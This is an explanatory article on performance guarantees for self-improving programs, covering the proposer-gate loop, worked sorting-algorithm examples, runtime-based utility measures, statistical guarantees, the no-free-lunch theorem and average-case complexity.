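# Performance Guarantees for Self-Improving Agents: When a Program's Change to Itself Is Provably Better on Average

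## Programs that change themselves, and what a guarantee would have to say

A self-improving agent is a computer program that can replace some or all of its own code to do its work better. Examples range from a sorting routine that retunes itself to the lists it receives to an AI system that designs its own successor. A performance guarantee for such an agent is a claim that a particular change will make the program better, backed by evidence available before the change takes effect. The theory behind these guarantees draws on computability theory (what programs can compute at all), complexity theory (how much time and memory a computation needs) and learning theory (what can be inferred from a sample about cases outside it).

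A rewrite rarely helps in every way. It may speed up common tasks but slow down rare ones, or give better answers but take longer to compute them. Most guarantees in this field therefore concern average performance over the tasks the agent is likely to meet.

### The agent and its score

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, defined an agent in a way that counts computing time from the start. They split the agent into a machine and a program. At each time step the machine feeds the program whatever the environment presents, runs it for a finite number of instructions and puts out an action, which may be no action at all if the computation has not finished. The designer supplies a utility function, a rule that gives a number to the whole history that results, and that number is the value of the program. If the agent may face several environments E, each with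 a probability p(E), the value is a weighted sum:

V(program) = Σ p(E) × V(program in E)

A sum of this kind, which adds up each possible result multiplied by its probability, is an expected value. A program that gains 10 points on nine tasks in ten and loses 40 on the tenth has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 points per task.

Tournament chess shows why the definition concerns programs and not just decisions. A program that searches every line of play to its end would pick the best move in each position, but it would run out of time long before it finished searching, so its value is that of a lost game.

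The *task distribution* gives the probability that the agent meets each task. A *time measure* converts the computation used on a task into a penalty, for example by counting steps, seconds, or steps up to a cutoff. The *performance score* of a program is the expected value of its results over the task distribution, after applying the time penalty. One program is an *average improvement* on another if its performance score is higher, even if it does worse on some tasks.

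### The self-modification loop

Self-modification means that an agent replaces some or all of its own program. This does not necessarily improve the agent. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) points to programs that rewrite their code only to disguise it, including computer viruses that evade detection software. To improve, an agent needs a way to find possible changes and a way to reject most of them.

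*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting loop in general form. The program now running is the *incumbent*. A *proposer* generates a *candidate*, a program that might replace it. A *gate* examines both programs and accepts or rejects the candidate. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate becomes the new incumbent; otherwise the incumbent stays. The proposer then generates another candidate. In systems built on language models, the candidate might be a code patch, a rewritten prompt or a new set of model weights, and the gate might be a test suite or a second model that reviews the change. The proposer and the gate can also be parts of the agent program, in which case a change to the program may alter them too.

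A gate is *sound* if it never accepts a candidate that is not an improvement, and *complete* if it never rejects one that is. Moser and colleagues observe that either property is trivial to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A wrong rejection leaves the agent unchanged and loses only the time spent, but a wrong acceptance installs a worse program, and every later round starts from it.

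This is why *certificates* are of interest. A certificate is evidence supplied with a candidate that the gate can check, such as a formal proof or a statistical bound on the candidate's score. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so a simple gate can rely on a certificate that took a lot of work to produce.

### A sorting routine that rewrites itself

Suppose a warehouse's software sorts a list of 1,000 orders many times a day, and we measure its running time by the number of times it compares two orders. The software currently uses merge sort, which halves the list, sorts each half and merges the results. Merge sort needs at most about n × log₂ n comparisons for a list of n items, or roughly 10,000 here. For simplicity, we assume it makes 10,000 comparisons on every list.

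Most of the lists arrive nearly in order, because each is the previous list with a few additions. The proposer therefore offers insertion sort, which takes the items one at a time and moves each left past any larger ones. According to Princeton's textbook page *Elementary Sorts*, the number of comparisons is at least the number of inversions (pairs of items in the wrong order) and at most that number plus the length of the list. A nearly sorted list of 1,000 items with 2,000 inversions therefore needs at most 3,000 comparisons. The same list in reverse order has 499,500 inversions, one for every pair, and needs about 500,000 comparisons.

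Worst-case analysis measures a program by the input that requires the most comparisons, and there the candidate needs 50 times as many as the incumbent. Average-case analysis weights each input by how often it occurs. If one list in 100 arrives in reverse order and the rest take 3,000 comparisons each, the candidate averages 0.99 × 3,000 + 0.01 × 500,000 = 7,970 comparisons, which beats the incumbent. If one list in 50 arrives in reverse order, the same candidate averages 12,940 and does worse than the incumbent. Whether the rewrite is an improvement on average therefore depends on the task distribution, and the break-even point is about one reversed list in 71.

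### Measured, actual and proved improvement

Three claims about a candidate are easy to confuse. *Measured improvement* means the candidate scored higher in a test. *Actual improvement* means its performance score over the real task distribution is higher. *Proved improvement* means a higher score follows by valid reasoning from stated assumptions.

A candidate program can do better in a test than the current program and still be worse on average. Suppose one list in 50 arrives in reverse order, which is enough to make the candidate worse, and the gate compares the two programs on 50 randomly chosen lists. With probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, the sample contains no reversed lists. The candidate then averages 3,000 comparisons against the current program's 10,000, so the gate accepts it, and the warehouse's average cost rises by nearly 30% even though the test was run correctly. With 500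 lists, the sample still contains few enough reversed lists to make the candidate look better about 22% of the time.

Now suppose the true rate is one reversed list in 100. The candidate is an improvement, but nobody can prove it without having established that rate or some limit on it. A true claim about another sorting program went unproved for years. Tim Peters designed TimSort for the programming language Python in 2002 and announced, without a proof, that its running time grows no faster than n log n. In *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) report that, to their knowledge, they were the first to prove this, more than ten years after several major languages had replaced quicksort with TimSort.

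The same history also shows that a program can be used successfully and still contain errors. When another group of researchers tried to prove formally that TimSort was correct, they found that a property its design relied on did not always hold. Python's developers adopted the group's proposed repair. Java's developers instead kept the old algorithm and adjusted some settings, and Auger and colleagues later found another error in the Java version that could make the sort fail while running.

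For the warehouse, a proof becomes possible once someone states the right assumption, such as that at most one list in 100 has more than 2,000 inversions. The Princeton bound then limits the candidate's average to 0.99 × 3,000 + 0.01 × 500,500 = 7,975 comparisons. A gate could check that certificate by arithmetic. But if the warehouse takes on a supplier whose lists all come in reverse order, the candidate becomes much slower than the program it replaced. The proof is still valid, but its assumption is now false, and checking the reasoning would not reveal that.

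A much stronger theorem of this kind exists for a sorting program that does retune itself. In *Self-Improving Algorithms* (2009), Ailon, Chazelle and colleagues assume that the number in each position of a list comes from its own fixed but unknown distribution, independently of the other positions. At first the program sorts with an ordinary method such as merge sort. It uses the first few lists (about log n, for lists of n numbers) to build one typical sorted list, whose values serve as dividers. It then counts how often the numbers from each position fall into each gap between dividers, and builds a search tree for each position that reaches the most common gaps in few comparisons. After this training phase, the program uses the trees to place each new number in its gap, then sorts the few numbers that share a gap.

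Ailon and colleagues prove that the trained sorter's expected running time is at most a constant multiple of n + H. H is the entropy of the sorted order, a measure in bits of how unpredictable that order is, and any sorter that works by comparisons must make at least H comparisons on average. For 1,000 numbers in uniformly random order, H is about 8,500, so the trained sorter can gain almost nothing over merge sort. If each of the 1,000 positions can hold only two different values, H is at most 1,000, even if individual lists look jumbled.

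The theorem's guarantee has limits. Training may fail, with probability at most 1/n, and the routine has to train again if the sources of the numbers change substantially. The theorem also requires the positions to be independent, because a sorter that matched this performance for every possible distribution would need an amount of storage that grows exponentially. *A Generalization of Self-Improving Algorithms* (Cheng, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) recovers the result for one kind of dependence, in which hidden groups of numbers each follow a common hidden variable. Because the constant is unspecified, the trained sorter may or may not beat merge sort on the warehouse's lists of 1,000. Yampolskiy warns more generally that constants ignored in theory can reverse the ranking of two programs in practice.

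### Where the question came from

The best-known account of machines that improve machines is the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), although Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces an earlier description by Good to 1959. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, making the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

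The argument gives a reason to expect at least one further step, since the people who built the first machine could not have designed a better one than it can. It leaves open how large the step would be, what resources it would take, and how the machine would recognise a better design. Extending the argument to many generations requires another premise. Yampolskiy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers supplied one, the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next system.

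That premise could well be false in a given case. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up source code and is run on its own code. The first pass might gain 20%, the second 3%, and after a few more passes no further gains are possible. The program improves itself, but *recursive self-improvement* also requires each change to make the agent better at finding further changes. Yampolskiy raises a more basic difficulty for software of general ability. A gain in one area may come with a loss in another, and then it is unclear whether the new version is an improvement.

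Later work replaced parts of the argument with definitions and proofs. In 1971 Good himself wrote about maximising expected utility while accounting for the resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian applied the idea to whole programs, asking which program does best on a given machine in a given range of environments. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after it finds a proof that the rewrite is beneficial. Ailon and colleagues proved their guarantee for a narrow task with an unknown distribution. Moser and colleagues treat the gate itself as a program and ask what any such program can decide.

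All of this work raises the questions of how to measure whether the candidate is better and what evidence would show that it is. The warehouse's rewrite, for example, is a gain or a loss depending on the task distribution and on how the measure penalizes time. The evidence may be a test, a statistical bound or a proof, each of which rests on different assumptions and can fail in different ways.

The last question is how many rounds the guarantee holds for. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each round makes the program fast on one more task but unable to solve another. With ten tasks and a time limit on each, the number solved within the limit rises from zero to five over five rounds, while the number the program could solve without the limit falls from ten to five. A gate that accepts any update that raises the timed score would accept all five, even though together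 they halve the number of tasks the agent can solve.

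## What it means for one program to be better than another

Before anyone can test or prove an improvement, they have to choose a score, and that choice involves the tasks the agent will meet, the value of its results and the computing time it uses. In Moser and colleagues' ten-task example, a gate that counted every solved task, no matter how long the solution took, would have rejected all five updates.

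### The performance score

Let D be the task distribution and x a task that comes from it. On task x, program p produces an output p(x) after a running time t_p(x). A utility function u assigns a number to each combination of output and time. The performance score J(p) is the expected value of that number:

J(p) = E_{x∼D} [ u( p(x), t_p(x) ) ]

Here E_{x∼D} is the expected value over tasks x drawn from D. It also averages over any random choices the program makes and any variation in the computer's speed. A candidate q is an average improvement on an incumbent p exactly when J(q) > J(p).

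Suppose a program plans delivery routes. A good route earns 10 points, a bad one earns 0, and each second of computing subtracts 0.1 points. A program that takes 20 seconds and finds a good route 90% of the time scores 9 − 2 = 7 on average. One that takes 40 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time scores 9.5 − 4 = 5.5. If each second subtracts only 0.01 points, the averages become 8.8 and 9.1, and the slower program is better.

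Moser and colleagues also use J, but for a score that depends only on a program's outputs. Under such a score, two programs that always give the same answers are equally good, so a change that only makes a program faster is never an improvement. They write J_T for a score that also depends on whether the program finishes within T steps. Below, J always includes running time.

Ranking programs by a single average needs a justification, and *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) provides one for programs that all give correct answers and differ only in running time. It starts from six conditions on a user's preferences. Four adapt the standard conditions of decision theory, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The other two are that finishing sooner is at least as good as finishing later, and that finishing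 before the deadline is strictly better than missing it. The paper proves that a user who meets all six conditions ranks programs by the expected value of some utility function, which never rises with running time and is lowest at the deadline.

The most disputed condition is independence, which requires that a choice between two gambles depend only on the parts where they differ. People's preferences sometimes violate it. Graham and colleagues reply that running time is a special case, because a user can limit the loss by stopping a long run. In their theorem, the user chooses the utility function, and if the programs also differ in the quality of their answers, the user has to decide how much time a better answer is worth.

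### Every task, most tasks or the average

The strongest claim about a candidate is that it does at least as well as the incumbent on every task and better on some. Such a candidate has a higher score under every distribution that can produce any of the tasks where it does better, so the comparison doesn't require knowing D. Removing a redundant calculation can improve a program this way, but most changes make it worse on some tasks.

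A weaker claim is that the candidate does better on most tasks. This ignores the size of the gains and losses, and it fails badly over repeated changes. Consider four programs and three equally common tasks, with running times in seconds:

| Program | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| After one change | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| After two changes | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
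| After three changes | 11 | 21 | 31 | 21 |

Each program is faster than the one before it on two of the three tasks. A gate that accepts any program that is faster on most tasks would accept all three changes, and the agent would end up slower on every task than when it began. A gate that requires a lower mean time would reject all three. More generally, if every accepted change raises the same score J, no series of changes can return the agent to its starting program.

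The average reflects the size of gains and losses, but it depends on how often each task occurs. Suppose the incumbent takes 10 seconds on every task, while the candidate takes 5 seconds on 99% of tasks and 1,000 seconds on the other 1%. The candidate's mean time is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95 seconds, about 50% longer than the incumbent's, even though the candidate is faster on 99% of tasks.

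Often D is known only roughly, so it is useful to show that the candidate is better under every distribution in some family. If slow tasks make up a fraction r of the total, the candidate's mean time is 5 + 995r seconds, which is below 10 seconds when r is less than 1/199, or about 0.5%. An engineer who can show that slow tasks are rarer than this knows that the candidate has the better mean time, even without knowing their exact frequency.

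One program can also score at least as well as another under every utility function that never rises with running time. This is true if the first program dominates the second. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) uses this condition, called first-order stochastic dominance. Program A dominates program B if, at every time t, A has finished at least as large a share of tasks as B, and at some time a larger share.

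Dominance is rare among good programs. Graham and colleagues looked for it in the results of the 2023 SAT Competition, a contest between programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true. The winning solver dominated only two of its rivals, which placed 8th and 16th. Neither program dominates in the example with two kinds of task. After 7 seconds the candidate has finished 99% of tasks and the incumbent none, but after 500 seconds the incumbent has finished them all and the candidate is still at 99%. So which program is better depends on how the score accounts for time.

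### How running time enters the score

Running time can mean the number of elementary steps a program takes or the number of seconds it takes on a clock. A step count is the same on any computer that follows the same rules, so proofs usually rely on it. But some steps take longer than others, and a program that spreads its work over eight processors may take more steps and still finish sooner. Clock time measures how long the user waits, but it also depends on the hardware and on whatever else the computer is doing, so an unchanged program can seem to get worse when its machine is busy. In their 2025 experiments, Graham and colleagues measured processor time, the seconds that the processor spends on the program itself.

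Very long runs make averages troublesome in either unit. Graham and colleagues (2022) describe two programs, each given 100 problems. Program A solves 99 problems in one second each and works on the last for 10 days without solving it. Program B works on every problem for 10 days and solves none. Almost anyone would choose A, but B could have the lower average solving time, since A might need 100 years for its last problem. If a bug stops both programs from ever finishing their long runs, both averages are infinite. Plain averages cause other difficulties in complexity theory. Leonid Levin's definition of average polynomial time avoids those difficulties by averaging a small power of the running time.

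Several other measures limit the effect of long runs. The table applies them to the incumbent that always takes 10 seconds and the candidate that takes 5 seconds or 1,000:

| Measure | Incumbent | Candidate | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time, no cutoff | 10 s | 14.95 s | Incumbent |
| Mean time, runs stopped at 100 s | 10 s | 5.95 s | Candidate |
| Share of tasks solved within 100 s | 100% | 99% | Incumbent |
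| Share of tasks solved within 7 s | 0% | 99% | Candidate |
| Mean time, failure at 100 s counted as 200 s | 10 s | 6.95 s | Candidate |
| Mean time, failure at 100 s counted as 1,000 s | 10 s | 14.95 s | Incumbent |
| Discounted reward, time constant 100 s | 0.905 | 0.942 | Candidate |
| Discounted reward, time constant 1,000 s | 0.990 | 0.989 | Incumbent |

With a cutoff at 100 seconds, the candidate's mean falls to 5.95 seconds, but the candidate fails on 1% of tasks. The mean counts each failure as a solution found in exactly 100 seconds. Graham and colleagues object that this gives no value to solving the problem. They compare it with a user who pays for each second of computing and receives a payment v for each solution.

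Suppose each second of computing lowers the score by one unit in the two-kinds-of-task example. The incumbent then averages v − 10 per task, and the candidate averages 0.99v − 5.95. The candidate is better if v is below 405, that is, if a solution is worth less than 405 seconds of computing. The capped mean corresponds to v = 0.

Competition organisers often use a penalised average, which counts each failure as c times the cutoff. This is equivalent to valuing a solution at (c − 1) times the cutoff. With a 100-second cutoff, a factor of 2 makes a solution worth 100 seconds and a factor of 10 makes it worth 900. The two penalised rows of the table disagree because the break-even value of 405 seconds lies between these values. Graham and colleagues point out that the penalised average can also fall when the cutoff rises, because fewer runs then fail. With a factor of 2, the candidate's penalised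 average falls from 24.93 seconds at a cutoff of 999 seconds to 14.95 seconds at a cutoff of 1,001.

Discounted reward multiplies the value of a result that takes t seconds by e^(−t/τ), so the result loses the same fraction of its remaining value every second. A larger time constant τ makes this loss slower. In this example, the candidate is better when τ is below about 625 seconds, and the incumbent is better when τ is above that. Graham and colleagues derive the same formula from uncertainty about the deadline. If a user knows only that the deadline comes after τ seconds on average, the exponential distribution requires the fewest further assumptions. Under that distribution, a run of t seconds finishes before the deadline with probability e^(−t/τ).

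The choice of measure also affects real comparisons. Graham and colleagues took the running times of 972 settings of the SAT solver minisat on 20,118 formulas and found the best setting under each of four utility functions. They then scored each of these settings under the other three functions. In the worst mismatch, the setting chosen under one function gave 63% of the utility of the best setting under another, although some pairs of functions were nearly interchangeable. When they rescored the parallel track of the 2021 SAT Competition, each utility function produced a different top three.

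The 2023 competition used a cutoff of 5,000 seconds and counted failures double. Graham and colleagues found that the winner would have kept first place at any cutoff above about 1,000 seconds, while at shorter cutoffs the solver in fourth place was generally better. When the utility function is in doubt, a gate can similarly compute both programs' scores over the plausible range of cutoffs and check whether their order ever changes.

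A candidate that a gate should reject as a replacement may still be useful as part of a program that is better than either of the original two. An agent could run the candidate until the 5-second cutoff and, if it has no answer, switch to the incumbent. The combined program would take 5 seconds on 99% of tasks and 15 seconds on the rest, a mean of 5.1 seconds, with no failures.

### When the environment does not wait

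So far the user has chosen the time penalty. When an agent acts in a changing environment, part of the penalty comes from what happens while the agent computes. *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework* (Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers) distinguishes two ways to model this. In a *locally synchronous* model, the agent and the environment each stop while the other computes, so the result is the same whether the agent thinks for a second or a billion years before it acts. Much of the theory of general agents uses this model.

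In a *synchronous* model, the agent and the environment both act in every cycle. Zimmermann and colleagues represent them as Moore machines, which have a finite number of internal states and read and output one symbol per cycle. The agent can spread a long calculation over many cycles, but until it finishes, the environment keeps receiving the agent's last output or a provisional one. Russell and Subramanian's agents may output no action while they compute, but their environment also keeps changing during that time.

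Zimmermann and colleagues use this difference to separate adaptation from self-improvement. Adaptation means finding a better action for the same situation, and it counts in both models. They reserve "self-improvement" for finding the same action faster by changing the agent itself, which counts only in the synchronous model. If the programs in the two-kinds-of-task example always choose the same actions and the environment waits, they have equal scores and the candidate is no improvement. If the environment doesn't wait, the candidate usually acts 5 seconds sooner, but on one task in 100 it leaves the environment with an outdated action for 1,000 seconds. That delay may do little harm if the program chooses adverts, but a program that steers a vehicle would probably crash it.

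A utility function that falls with running time can express the trade-off between the quality of an action and its speed without a moving environment, so Zimmermann and colleagues' claim that other frameworks cannot express it is too strong. The advantage of the synchronous model is that the penalty for delay follows from the environment and needs no separate estimate.

Their standard also compares agents by their worst case rather than their average. An agent's loss in an environment is the gap between its score and the best score that any agent in a given family gets there. A *Gödel agent* is one whose largest loss in any environment is as small as possible. (This is not Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.) For example, the family could consist of the incumbent and the candidate, with one environment that contains only ordinary tasks and another that contains only slow ones. The incumbent's largest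 loss is 5 seconds per task, in the first environment, and the candidate's is 990 seconds per task, in the second. The incumbent is therefore the Gödel agent, however rare the slow tasks are. This standard suits an agent whose designer has no idea which environment it will face, but it would rule out many changes that are very likely to help.

### The form of a guarantee for a learned change

An agent that learns from examples has only a sample of tasks, so it cannot calculate J exactly. Its guarantee has to allow for an unlucky sample, and usually takes this form:

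With probability at least 1 − δ over the training tasks, J(candidate) ≥ J(incumbent) + ε.

The margin ε is a positive amount fixed in advance, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The probability 1 − δ is taken over the training tasks the agent might have received and any random choices in its search, while the expectation in J is taken over the future tasks the chosen program will face.

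Suppose δ is 5% and the margin is one second per task. If 1,000 companies each ran the same procedure on their own samples, on average at most 50 of them would install a program that failed to save a second per task. The 5% includes the chance that a test happens to miss the rare tasks. It does not mean that 5% of future tasks go badly. If slow tasks make up 0.1% of the total, the candidate in the two-kinds-of-task example saves about 4 seconds per task on average but still takes 1,000 seconds on each slow one. A user who cannot tolerate such slow runs needs a different utility function, since a smaller δ would not prevent them.

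*Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) describes a procedure that tests a set of programs and provably returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, one whose score is within ε of the best in the set. If the set includes the incumbent, this ensures only that the new program is at most ε worse. To guarantee an improvement, a gate has to check that the candidate's lowest plausible score exceeds the incumbent's highest plausible score.

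"Performance Guarantees for Self-Improving Agents" explains why mean running time can't guarantee that one program is better than another without further assumptions. Even if a program has finished quickly on every task so far, the next task could take long enough to make its true mean as large as you like. This problem goes away with a utility that stays between 0 and 1 and falls towards 0 as running time grows, because a very long run can lower the utility by at most 1. The agent can then stop its test runs at some cutoff and know that whatever happens later would make little difference to the utility.

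The 2022 paper gives a formula for how much testing is enough. To estimate a program's score to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to make

m = (ln(2/δ) / 2) × ((2 − ε) / ε)²

runs and stop each one at the time when its utility has fallen to ε/2. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, m is 666. With discounted reward and a time constant of 100 seconds, each run can stop after about 300 seconds. These numbers hold for every program, including one whose mean running time is infinite. But in the table above the two programs differ by only 0.037 on this measure, and by the same formula it would take more than 20,000 runs of each to tell them apart.

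A guarantee about the best program in a set does not cover programs outside it. The 2025 paper therefore adds γ, an upper limit on the probability that the next setting from a random proposer would be better than the best one so far. A proposer that learns where good settings lie tends to find better ones, but its choices are no longer random. Graham and colleagues handle this by choosing every second setting at random, so the guarantee needs up to twice as many settings.

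Methods with guarantees of this kind used to be much less practical than methods without them. Graham and colleagues ran their procedure, COUP, for four days on each of 80 combinations of a SAT solver and a set of formulas, and compared it with SMAC, a widely used tuning method that offers no guarantee. The results were within 10% of each other in 71 cases; SMAC did better in 5 and COUP in 4. The proved bounds varied more, and for every solver ε was still large after four days on at least one set of formulas.

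### Paying for the search

A candidate can score higher and still save less time than it took to find. If a search takes C seconds of computing and the new program saves s seconds per task, the agent recovers the search time after C/s tasks. With a 10,000-second search and a saving of 4 seconds per task, that takes 2,500 tasks. An agent with only 1,000 tasks left would lose 6,000 seconds overall, while one with 10,000 tasks left would gain 30,000.

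The time spent finding an improvement has to include failed searches. If only one search in five yields an acceptable candidate, each success takes 50,000 seconds on average and breaks even after 12,500 tasks. The 666 test runs above could take up to another 200,000 seconds, far more than the search itself. These break-even estimates hold only if the task distribution stays the same until the break-even point, so an agent whose tasks change often can justify only short searches.

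*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) reports this calculation for meta agents, which are language-model systems that design other agents. On average, the new agents cost more per question than the hand-written ones they started from, so any saving had to come from more correct answers. On two question-answering benchmarks, DROP and MMLU, the best new agents reached a lower cost per correct answer, including the cost of designing them, only after about 15,000 questions.

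*MetaAgent* (2025) reports a similar trade-off on a small set of machine-learning and software tasks, where automatic design used extra tokens (the units of text by which language model use is billed) at the start and fewer per task later. It also reports that designing a new system for every case cost more than designing one for a whole type of task, as one would expect when each design's cost is spread over only one task.

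### No free lunch

All of these comparisons depend on D, and it would be convenient to have a candidate that is better whatever D is. For one broad class of problems this is impossible in a precise sense. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider programs that search for a good solution by trying possible solutions one at a time and seeing the cost of each. They assume a finite set of possible solutions and a finite set of possible costs. A problem f is any assignment of a cost to each solution. A search program a uses the results so far to choose its next trial, and it never repeats one. After m trials it has a record d of the costs it has seen. The theorem states that, for any two search programs a₁ and a₂ and any record d,

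Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible problem. If every problem is equally likely, then, all search programs have the same average performance, on any measure that depends only on the costs they have seen. Randomised programs are no exception. A program that always moves towards better solutions does no better on average than one that always moves towards worse ones.

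For example, suppose there are three boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize, which gives eight possible arrangements. A program opens two boxes and succeeds if it finds at least one prize. Opening boxes 1 and 2 succeeds in six of the eight arrangements. Any other method also succeeds in six, including opening box 1 and then choosing box 2 or box 3 according to what was inside. Whatever the program has seen, each unopened box has a prize in half of the arrangements still possible, so earlier results don't help it choose the next box.

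Now suppose the only prize is always in box 3. A program that opens box 3 first succeeds every time, and one that opens boxes 1 and 2 always fails. Switching from the second program to the first is an improvement under this D, and this doesn't contradict the theorem. The new program does worse on other arrangements, but the agent never meets them. Wolpert and Macready describe the advantage in terms of how well a program is aligned with the distribution of problems.

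The theorem therefore makes a choice of D unavoidable for this kind of search. A claim that a candidate searches better, without specifying the problems, is false when all problems are equally likely. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, suggest that many papers would never appear if their authors had to explain how they had escaped the theorem. The usual explanation would be that the problems people care about are a tiny and unusual part of all possible problems, most of which are tables of costs with no pattern.

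Wolpert and Macready add that a pattern in the problems helps a program only if the program uses that particular pattern. They prove similar results for averages over all possible distributions, so knowing only that D is not uniform gives no reason to prefer one program over another. Every program also does equally well on average under some non-uniform distributions, such as when the cost of each solution is drawn independently from the same distribution.

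The theorem's conditions still allow other kinds of improvement. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct trials and explicitly exclude clock time. Two programs that try the same solutions in the same order are therefore equal under the theorem, even if one takes a second per trial and the other an hour. Repeating old trials doesn't count against a program either. If the score includes running time, speeding up trials or avoiding repeats can raise J under every distribution. The theorem also excludes methods such as branch and bound, which uses the costs of partly built solutions to discard whole groups of solutions at once.

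Two programs with equal averages can also differ in their worst cases. Wolpert and Macready point out that one program might beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose by a small margin on many, leaving their averages equal. A designer who wants to avoid large losses, such as the designer of a Gödel agent, then has a reason to choose the first program.

Wolpert and Macready show that, without further assumptions, a search program's past results on a problem give no reason to expect similar results on the rest of that problem. This is the consequence most relevant to an agent that learns. The learned guarantee addresses the corresponding difficulty across tasks by assuming that the training tasks and future tasks are independent draws from the same D. The agent then doesn't need to know D, because the training tasks provide information about it.

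## What average-case complexity adds

The score J ranks two programs under one task distribution. It doesn't show how either program's performance will change as the tasks get larger, or how much room for improvement is left. Average-case complexity theory addresses both by studying how much computation a problem needs on typical inputs and how that amount grows with input size.

### Distributional problems

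Complexity theory usually classifies a problem by its hardest inputs. A program runs in *polynomial time* if, on every input of length n, it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time programs can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time program can check the evidence for a "yes". SAT, which asks whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true, is in NP because a program can quickly check any proposed values. SAT is also *NP-complete*, meaning that a polynomial-time program for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such program exists, and so that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

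Leonid Levin founded average-case complexity theory in 1986. *Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008) recounts his observation that a problem as hard as SAT might still be easy on most inputs, or on most of the inputs that matter in practice. A *distributional problem* is therefore a pair (L, D), where L is a problem and D gives the probability of each input. In *Average-Case Complexity* (2008), Bogdanov and Trevisan use a separate distribution Dₙ for each input size n to study how difficulty changes as n grows.

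The input distribution can change how the work grows with input size. Insertion sort needs about n²/4 comparisons for n items in random order, but at most 3n if no list has more than 2n inversions.

Much of the theory considers only *samplable* distributions, those whose inputs a polynomial-time program can generate from random bits. An agent's tasks plausibly come from such a distribution, since some process in the world has to produce them in a reasonable time.

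The theory's results describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow as its inputs get larger without limit. No problem is hard in this sense for an agent that only ever meets a fixed, finite set of tasks, because a program can store all the answers in a table. The results may also apply only to inputs larger than any the agent will meet.

### Why expected polynomial time is fragile

The obvious definition of "efficient on average" is that the expected running time is at most a polynomial in n. Suppose that a program takes 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of inputs and n steps on the rest. Its expected time is

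2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ + (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) × n ≈ n + 1

so it counts as efficient. Now run it on a simpler kind of computer, which needs t² steps to reproduce t steps of the original. The expected time becomes

2⁻ⁿ × 2²ⁿ + (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) × n² ≈ 2ⁿ + n²

which is exponential. For n = 20, the average rises from 21 steps to more than a million, although all but about one input in a million take only 400 steps. In worst-case theory this cannot happen, because the square of a polynomial is another polynomial. Here the same program passes the test on one computer and fails it on another.

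The median running time doesn't have this defect, but it doesn't reflect how long the algorithm takes on the slower half of inputs. Bogdanov and Trevisan give the example of an algorithm that takes about n² steps on two-thirds of inputs and about 2ⁿ on the rest. Its median time is polynomial, but few people would call it efficient. The 99th percentile has the same problem with the slowest 1% of inputs.

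Levin's solution was to average a power of the running time. A program runs in *average polynomial time* if there is some ε > 0 for which

E[ t(x)^ε ] = O(n)

where t(x) is the running time on an input x from Dₙ, and O(n) means at most a constant times n. The program in the example passes on the original computer with ε = 1, because its expected time is about n + 1. On the slower computer it passes with ε = 1/2, because the square root of t² is t, which has the same expected value as before. If a computer needed t^k steps, ε = 1/k would work. The program that is slow on a third of inputs fails, as it should. Its average is at least 2^(εn)/3, which outgrows every multiple of n however small ε is.

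An equivalent definition requires long runs to become rarer as they become longer. For some polynomial p and some ε > 0, the probability that a run takes at least T steps must be at most p(n)/T^ε. This follows from Levin's condition by Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its mean:

Pr[t ≥ T] = Pr[t^ε ≥ T^ε] ≤ E[t^ε] / T^ε = O(n) / T^ε

A program that meets this condition finishes in polynomial time on all but a fraction 1/n of inputs, though it may still take exponential time on a few.

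Levin's condition would make a poor score for a gate, because programs that take n steps and n¹⁰ steps both satisfy it and would score the same. Comparing the averages of t^ε doesn't help, because the ranking can depend on ε. In the earlier example of a candidate that is usually fast but occasionally takes 1,000 seconds, the incumbent has the lower mean time (ε = 1), but the candidate has the lower mean square root of time (ε = 1/2), at 2.53 compared with 3.16. Levin's definition allows any ε that satisfies the condition, but the penalty for time in J has to reflect what the user wants.

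Some purposes also need a different standard. Bogdanov and Trevisan recount the cryptographer Adi Shamir's 1979 point about a program that breaks a code quickly for two-thirds of keys and takes a very long time for the others. The code is insecure even though the program has a huge expected running time and fails Levin's test.

### Giving up and getting it wrong

In practice, someone has to stop a very long run. An *errorless heuristic* either gives the right answer or reports failure. A *heuristic algorithm* in Bogdanov and Trevisan's wider sense may give wrong answers on a small fraction of inputs, with no sign that they are wrong.

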